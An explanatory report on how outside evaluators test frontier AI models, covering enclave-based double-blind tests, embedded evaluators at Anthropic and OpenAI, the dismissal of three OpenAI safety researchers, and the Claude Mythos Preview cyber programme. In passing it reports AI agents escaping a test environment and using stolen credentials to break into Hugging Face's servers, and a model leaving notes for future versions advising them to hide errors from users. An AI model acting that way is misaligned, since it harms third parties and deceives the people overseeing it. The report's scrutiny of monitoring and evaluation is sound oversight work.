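In August 2026 Google announced a test with real secrets, in which the evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini model and Google could not see their questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's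 AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* fairly presents the evaluation as the milestone that the 2024 trial had not reached. But the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the public had been using it for a year. Nobody has yet shown that a company would put an unreleased flagship model through the same process. The published accounts come from the organisations that took part.

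Trask and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to wider use. Legal agreements and code review still take the most effort. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and rewriting it with public components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Anyone can read the operating system's code, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact version that ran because each build needs a private key.

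A more basic weakness is that, in this test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against the user. AVERI relied on Google to confirm that nobody had tampered with the enclave that hid AVERI's questions from Google. Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware still made cheating difficult, and nothing suggests that Google tried to cheat. A cloud provider with no stake in the result would be better, and the 2024 trial had one because it ran on Microsoft's cloud.

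Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini test used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such processors just to hold its weights. The enclaves would then have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model's design.

Enclaves can probably replace in-person testing when the evaluator knows every question beforehand, but they suit exploration much less well. A researcher studying a network's internals usually decides what to try next after seeing the last result, and each new piece of code would need approval from both sides. Ten rounds at the pace of the 2024 trial would take four hours and forty minutes, with everyone on the call throughout. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler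 procedures as well as better technology.

An enclave also does not control what happens to hazardous results. AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's answers to prompts about chemical and biological weapons. If an answer had contained a usable method, keeping it secret would have depended on those staff members, as it would after any other test.

### Government testers

Governments get access that most non-profits do not. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institute and its American counterpart several versions of the filters that guard their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also supplied details of how the safeguards work, their known weaknesses and the scores they give to individual messages. Much of this access falls under AL2. The institute's *How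 we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as voluntary, so a company could presumably end the arrangement, as it could with METR.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has agreements with five US developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations. In 2025 the government directed it towards national security, including searching for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign AI systems. It does some of its testing in classified settings.

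In classified testing, unlike most outside testing, the most sensitive material belongs to the tester. Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct requires knowing the correct answer, which the government keeps secret. Even the questions may reveal what officials worry about. Most evaluators could not take part even if the company waived all its own confidentiality. American rules allow people to see classified information only if they have a clearance and need it for their work, and they normally have to handle it in an approved place.

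In principle, an enclave could hide the government's questions from the company. NIST is working with OpenMined to use PySyft for evaluations that meet the security requirements of both developers and the owners of sensitive data, and hopes to base voluntary standards on the results. But someone still has to write the classified questions and mark the answers. An evaluator at a non-profit can test a model from home under an NDA, whatever her nationality, if the company agrees. For a classified test, she would also need a clearance, which few foreigners can get, and would have to work in an approved facility.

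## METR's staff inside Anthropic

Evaluators can also work inside an AI company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to let outside evaluators into the companies, and he said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

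Amodei was proposing what the industry calls an *embedded evaluator*, a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the developer's offices or systems. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such staff can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to employees. An ordinary pre-release test shows how a nearly finished model behaves, but it can't show that somebody ignored a warning six months earlier. METR had already tried a small version of this. It lists a March 2026 exercise in which one staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

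### Negotiating what evaluators may publish

Two people familiar with the talks that followed Amodei's pledge said that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that an evaluator's staff, after working inside one of them, would take its trade secrets to a rival.

The fear is reasonable, because METR has handled confidential material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also makes it an attractive target for thieves. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

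The companies and evaluators discussed two precautions. The first was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which might stop someone copying files but would discourage staff from speaking frankly if the observer sat in on interviews. The second was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators would still remember what they had seen when they moved on, and because few people have the skills for this work, a bar would leave some companies with weaker evaluators.

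Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have eased its demands in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could choose their methods, conclusions and what to publish, while it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. Reuters' sources were anonymous and Anthropic had a reputation to protect, so it is hard to tell how much the company changed its position that week and how much it was describing one it already held.

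Another person who had dealt with the companies described a problem that a change of tone would not solve. A company's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence of risk. For example, details of how a company trains its models might show how quickly those models will become dangerous, but would also help a competitor catch up.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

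### What the six can see and publish

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make everything relevant to its safety work public, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage.

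Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) are off limits to METR's staff. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their data, and a company can lose the legal protection of its lawyers' advice by showing it to outsiders. Withholding privileged material may still hide something important, because companies often investigate serious incidents through their lawyers.

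The restriction on architecture is more debatable. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, and that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Full white-box access would reveal the architecture, so the six presumably don't have that access. They may know a great deal about how Anthropic makes decisions but be unable to search inside its models for hidden behaviour.

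Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 test, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

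Confidentiality also applies within METR. The six have signed binding agreements, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six's work. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six people and 45% with sixty, so limiting access greatly reduces the risk. But it also prevents the rest of METR from checking the evidence. If the six misread an internal document, the people best placed to notice are Anthropic's own employees.

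### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR describes the assessment as "high-access". It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

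For this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR does some of its work for Anthropic under separate agreements, so this broader right may not apply to everything the six write. If it does, the promise of narrow redactions does little to limit what Anthropic can remove.

Research acceleration was probably close to a worst case for redaction, because evidence that a company's research is accelerating is likely to show competitors how to accelerate theirs. A report on whether a model had deceived its users would reveal less about how to build one, and might lose less to redaction.

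METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure what to make of it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers lose little by relying on an evaluator's summary of clear evidence but need to see ambiguous evidence to form their own view.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and its notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. By contrast, its spring pilot had left some redactions unmarked.

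### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | Nobody named in Reuters' report |
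| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gives new evaluators less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports in the year before its staff got desks at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish.

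A careful SPAR mentor might extend trust in similar stages, but Anthropic, unlike the mentor, is the subject of the research. An evaluator in the first tier needs Anthropic's approval for its early reports, and Anthropic then decides whether to promote it. If a harsh report delayed that promotion, outsiders would probably never know. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so. SecureBio's terms do not yet match what Amodei said about editorial control.

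### Accenture's planned role

Anthropic had named another embedded evaluator before METR. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, led by Faculty, an AI company Accenture bought earlier in the year. Faculty is to test models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

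The main objection concerns Accenture's other business with Anthropic. The two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it could also lose money if a bad report on Claude put off those customers. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions.

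Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly in the first phase. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to meet a strict reading of that rule, but the people at Faculty who write the reports could still worry about losing an important client. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

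METR avoids these problems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists its funders as individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still doubt METR's independence because it came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic also has ties. Their criticism has some force, because a shared worry about dangerous AI could make METR too ready to accept Anthropic's worldview, though it seems more likely to make METR overstate a risk than hide one. Using evaluators with different backgrounds would help correct for this, which is a reason to include firms like Faculty if someone other than Anthropic pays them.

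### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic defends embedding METR's staff by comparing them to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous bets before they harm the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

The comparison with bank examiners supports placing METR's staff inside Anthropic, because an AI company knows far more about its models than a visitor could learn in a week. But METR has less power than bank examiners. A bank cannot send its examiners home, and they can call on a regulator with the authority to penalise it, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and cannot make it fix anything. However, METR can publish its findings, while American bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so the public may learn more from METR than it would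 from a bank examiner.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in comments published by Global Security Mag, welcomed the arrangement but said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks, by contrast, have whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate, and decades of established procedure. With an employee's access, the six also receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

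How much this matters depends on what they are looking for. Suppose the six read a random 5% of Anthropic's internal records. They would have a 5% chance of finding a problem that appears in only one record, and about a 92% chance of finding one that appears in 50. A small team can therefore find bad habits, such as routinely skipping a safety check, but will probably miss a single concealed incident. An employee who tells them where to look could help more than months of reading, which is a good reason for METR to insist on private interviews.

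Krell calls the six researchers a pilot and wants Anthropic to add more as its models become more capable. That seems right, although more evaluators would also increase the risk of a leak, and they would need the right skills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, and that its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are the hardest of these for an embedded team, because outsiders can't rerun an analysis of confidential records.

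### Which terms needed an office

METR could have secured the right to publish through a contract alone. Evaluators in Anthropic's second tier are due to get much the same publication rights as METR, but not near-employee access. In the spring pilot, METR worked mostly from outside the companies and published without their approval.

The equipment does not need an office either. Anthropic could send a laptop to an evaluator's home, log everything done on it and block copying. KnowBe4 caught its impostor through a laptop like this. Software permissions can keep customer data and architecture out of reach in any location, and the information barrier inside METR depends on the six keeping quiet wherever they are. Supervision in an office makes it harder to photograph a screen, though, and that may have reassured Anthropic enough to open systems it would have closed to people working remotely.

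The office probably matters most for talking to employees. The six can ask a question over lunch, hear about a project that nobody thought to write down, and become familiar enough that someone brings them a worry. The experiments on trust also favoured talking face to face. A worried employee may be reluctant to speak on a company video call that the employer could record.

Even that advantage would not require six people to be at Anthropic all year. Anthropic could bring an evaluator in for a few weeks to meet people, then let her do most of the reading elsewhere. For an independent volunteer, getting the contract would be harder than doing the reading. Anthropic made its agreement with METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for a year, has its own confidentiality rules, and would lose access to every AI company if one of its staff leaked information.

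## OpenAI and its outside assessors

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, let outside evaluators into its offices before either company had promised to embed them. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were seeking information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

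### Six days on site

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, which was Redwood Research according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Mother Jones reports that the three at first had only two days in OpenAI's offices. The company invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. METR published its report in late August.

The investigators had more records than they could read. They wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they rated significantly below human researchers in judgement and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said on X that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

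Checking such output takes time, and the three had at most 18 working days on site between them. If each could compare 50 of the agents' claims a day with the original records, the team could check at most 900, which a group of agents could produce in an afternoon. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, because a reviewer can check a claim against the records but won't know to look for a message the agents overlooked. Using more agents may not help much, because copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things.

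More days in the office would probably have helped more. The team could also have had more time if OpenAI had let them take the records away, but the records presumably described its security in detail, and it had been breached only weeks earlier. Mother Jones has a point in calling the study incomplete. Still, Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, credits the outsiders with revealing the scale of the incident.

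### Three dismissals

Korbak lost his job about a month after METR's report came out. On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Some of the conduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal named the three as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

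OpenAI's research leaders said more in a note of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in public. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They did not describe the breach.

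In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to an open letter from the three researchers, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

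Both men suspect a deeper motive. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thinks the company punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI and the researchers both connect the dismissals with information that went to outside evaluators, but they disagree about whether the researchers had permission to share it. Korbak's job must have required him to tell METR a lot, but not necessarily everything. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers sent and which rule it allegedly broke. OpenAI's silence about these details may be ordinary discretion about personnel, as it says, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the accusation. The researchers' belief about the company's real motive is an unproven inference.

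Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but it was narrower than METR had proposed.

The effect on colleagues is harder to judge. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and worried that their employer would search their personal phones for messages to the three and to outside groups. CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed his characterisation. His post is second-hand evidence that employees were afraid, but it does not show that OpenAI searched anyone's phone. The fear he describes would be reasonable even if OpenAI is right about all three, because employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong can only be sure of avoiding the same mistake by telling evaluators very little.

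### Four agreements

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published on 22 September. They rely on the *safety case*, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing an activity's risks. A safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and it must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence held up, whether training rewarded deception, and whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case.

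A week later, Apollo Research went further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. It said that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

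On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", its name for embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the four pilots and the protocols for the assessors' work.

Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. It will test four of OpenAI's claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that models do not attempt it even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One reason for concern is an OpenAI finding, cited in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from users.

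METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can choose its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example of the incidents it wanted to analyse. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two also intend to assess OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but have not settled the terms.

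Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The six-week assessment begins in early December, so it has no findings yet.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability and will study what happens inside models while OpenAI trains them. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of its findings. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI's own staff could do much the same job, and the arrangement gives the public little independent check on the company.

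Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms in the most detail. The table also draws on OpenAI's protocols and press accounts.

| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Length | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027. |
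| Team size | Apollo Research: six people. |
| Access | Apollo Research: relevant code and data, results of training runs with the models' reasoning, and questions to half-trained versions. METR: versions of the model from one training run, with records of its behaviour. Transluce: a handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents. Goodfire: models' internals during training. |
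| Staff approval | OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. |
| Devices | OpenAI supplies Transluce with on-site devices and pays for its computing. |
| Workspace | A secure, on-site environment under OpenAI's protocols. Transluce gets temporary space. |
| Talking to employees | Apollo Research may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others. If anyone else approaches it, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. |
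| Attestation | Apollo Research may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
| Redaction | Both: OpenAI can request cuts to confidential material. It may not ask Apollo Research for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Cooling-off periods | OpenAI's protocols provide for them, and for disclosure of conflicts of interest. |
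| Publication | Apollo Research: two reports. Transluce: one report, with nothing about internal-only models. Goodfire: findings as the work goes on. |

### The secure on-site environment

Transluce's terms best show what OpenAI's protocols mean in practice by "a secure, on-site environment". Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's building on OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, so the models, transcripts and documents can stay on the company's own machines. A report leaves the building after OpenAI has had a chance to read it and ask for cuts. This is a much simpler way to prevent a leak than the export limits and secure enclaves that remote work requires.

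ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's view that some outside investigations "need sustained, on-site work with sensitive systems", while others mainly examine models at or near release, or public documents. Transluce's work includes both kinds. In the spring, METR had read the raw reasoning of several companies' internal models while working mostly off-site, so access to the models alone would not necessarily have required Transluce to work on-site. The training transcripts and safety case documents are probably harder to share off-site, because they show a competitor how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

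Working on OpenAI's infrastructure has a drawback for Transluce too. It may use some of its own tools and tests on the models, but running them there probably lets OpenAI see the questions, which Google's double-blind trial was designed to prevent.

When assessors leave OpenAI, they face cooling-off periods, which normally bar people from certain jobs for a set time after sensitive work. Here they could stop an assessor from taking OpenAI's methods directly to a competitor, and perhaps from taking a job at OpenAI soon after writing a favorable report about it. Both aims are sensible, but the waiting periods reduce the supply of assessors, who are already scarce. If a team of six works for four months and must then wait six months before a similar assignment, each person is available for four months in every ten, so keeping six assessors on site all year would take fifteen people. METR has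 fewer than 50 full-time staff for all of its work, and six of them are already at Anthropic.

### What employees can tell the assessors

Apollo Research's rules on conversations show how much OpenAI controls. For example, if an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a week, the researcher can use the remark as a lead but cannot publish it on the engineer's word alone. She can report the gap if she finds it in the monitoring records. Otherwise she has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the remark is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

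The rule is reasonable because engineers misremember things, and office gossip would be a poor basis for accusing a company of carelessness. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to answer. But asking for an attestation tells the company that somebody talked. If only a few employees were approved to talk and knew about the monitor, the company could quickly guess who it was. So soon after the dismissals, that risk is likely to discourage employees from talking.

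An assessor who may talk only to a short list of approved employees is less likely to hear about a problem, and employees' fear of speaking lowers the chance further. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The formula used for leaks gives an 89% chance that at least one does. If the assessor may talk to only three of the ten, the chance falls to 49%. If fear also cuts each person's chance of mentioning it to 5%, it falls to 14%.

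Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. She thought that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and said that none could read Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. Access to Slack would matter even if interviews were unrestricted, because old messages can show what people said about a failed test at the time, before anyone knew that an outsider would ask.

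OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. This makes the rule less strict, but OpenAI still decides. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, Anthropic staff may share information with the evaluators much as they would with a colleague.

### Findings the public may not see

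Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. At least one of the models it can test is internal-only. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

This hides some of the results that would matter most. Apollo Research argues for embedding on the grounds that severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Transluce could presumably publish more about a model once OpenAI had released it, but OpenAI doesn't release every model. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. If Transluce had studied that model, the model's bad behavior would have kept the results private indefinitely under the rule.

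OpenAI has some reason for the rule because competitors could learn what is coming from a detailed account of an unreleased model. But a ban on all results goes much further than is needed to prevent that. Transluce could report how often an unnamed internal model deceived its testers without revealing how the model works or when it will go on sale.

For other redactions, Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research can explain how the cuts limit what readers can assess. Transluce takes disagreements about access or redaction to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. All of them are part of OpenAI or the foundation behind it, so the assessors' main leverage is their right to describe disputes publicly.

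OpenAI's protocols also provide for a delay before publication, and its September principles allow a company time to fix what assessors find. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure when assessors find a way around a safeguard, but it makes much less sense when they find that staff skipped a safety check. Publishing that at once would endanger nobody, and a delay would mostly help the company prepare its response.

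### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

The strongest evidence that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. The three dismissed researchers went further and called the agreements a retreat. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left OpenAI, and that he had asked colleagues why, given Altman's public commitment.

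thezvi, who welcomes the pilots, points out another gap. None of the four assessments has the main job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's September principles had asked assessors to find out exactly that about its safety cases. Apollo Research will test claims about how models behave, and Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's tests, but neither will audit whether staff did what they promised to do.

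OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September. The work is new enough that a cautious start is defensible, and a company that had just found its own agents escaping from a test environment might also want to limit how many people can access its most sensitive systems.

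The reply does less to explain the particular limits. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a set of minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to describe its pilot. METR had written in October that independent evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Neither is an official standard, but OpenAI could have adopted either. Altman's promise also set a benchmark, and OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know that its employees can read Slack.

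The evidence that OpenAI will deepen access is modest so far. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that the follow-up in early 2027 should involve broader access to models and tests, and should cover how test results affect the decision to release a model. The details are unsettled, as is METR's second assessment. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for during the pilot, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. That list will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the pledge or the criticism of it.

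## Claude Mythos Preview: research that finds security holes

OpenAI brings Transluce's assessors into its own building to keep its secrets there. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave several dozen organisations access over the internet to an unreleased model that could help people break into computers. It chose them largely for the importance of the software they look after.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

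Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose programming skill makes it very good at finding vulnerabilities, mistakes in software that an attacker can use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious ones in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

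A company benefits from advertising its product as too powerful to sell, so outside evidence is valuable here. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025, and the model succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

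With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. Still, Anthropic's claims were clearly more than marketing. A newer version passed all of AISI's attack simulations the following month, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

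The ability to find security holes helps both maintainers who repair programs and thieves who break into them. Anthropic wanted maintainers to have access to the model first, because at the time of the announcement it knew of no fix for over 99% of the flaws it had found. In May it added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The developer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). But the head start helps only while attackers lack a similar model, and Anthropic expected other companies to have one soon.

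### Who received the model

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model remotely, through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

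At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the partners had asked for confidentiality themselves. Companies have reason not to publicise the security holes in their own products, but the rule also prevented partners from sharing methods that could have helped people outside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic began letting partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

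Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, for a total of roughly 200, and required new members to meet its security criteria, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Rationing a scarce tool this way is sensible, but it favours large institutions. Anthropic partly made up for this by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

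### How coordinated disclosure works

Finding a flaw in someone else's program creates a secret that the finder wants to give away, but in the right order. Security researchers usually follow these steps:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw to make sure that it is real.
2. The finder reports it privately to the program's maintainers, ideally with a suggested fix.
3. The maintainers have a set time to repair it, usually 90 days.
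4. The maintainers release a corrected version, called a patch.
5. The finder waits while users install the patch. The security firm Trail of Bits allows 30 days in Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, and Anthropic describes about 45 as the convention.
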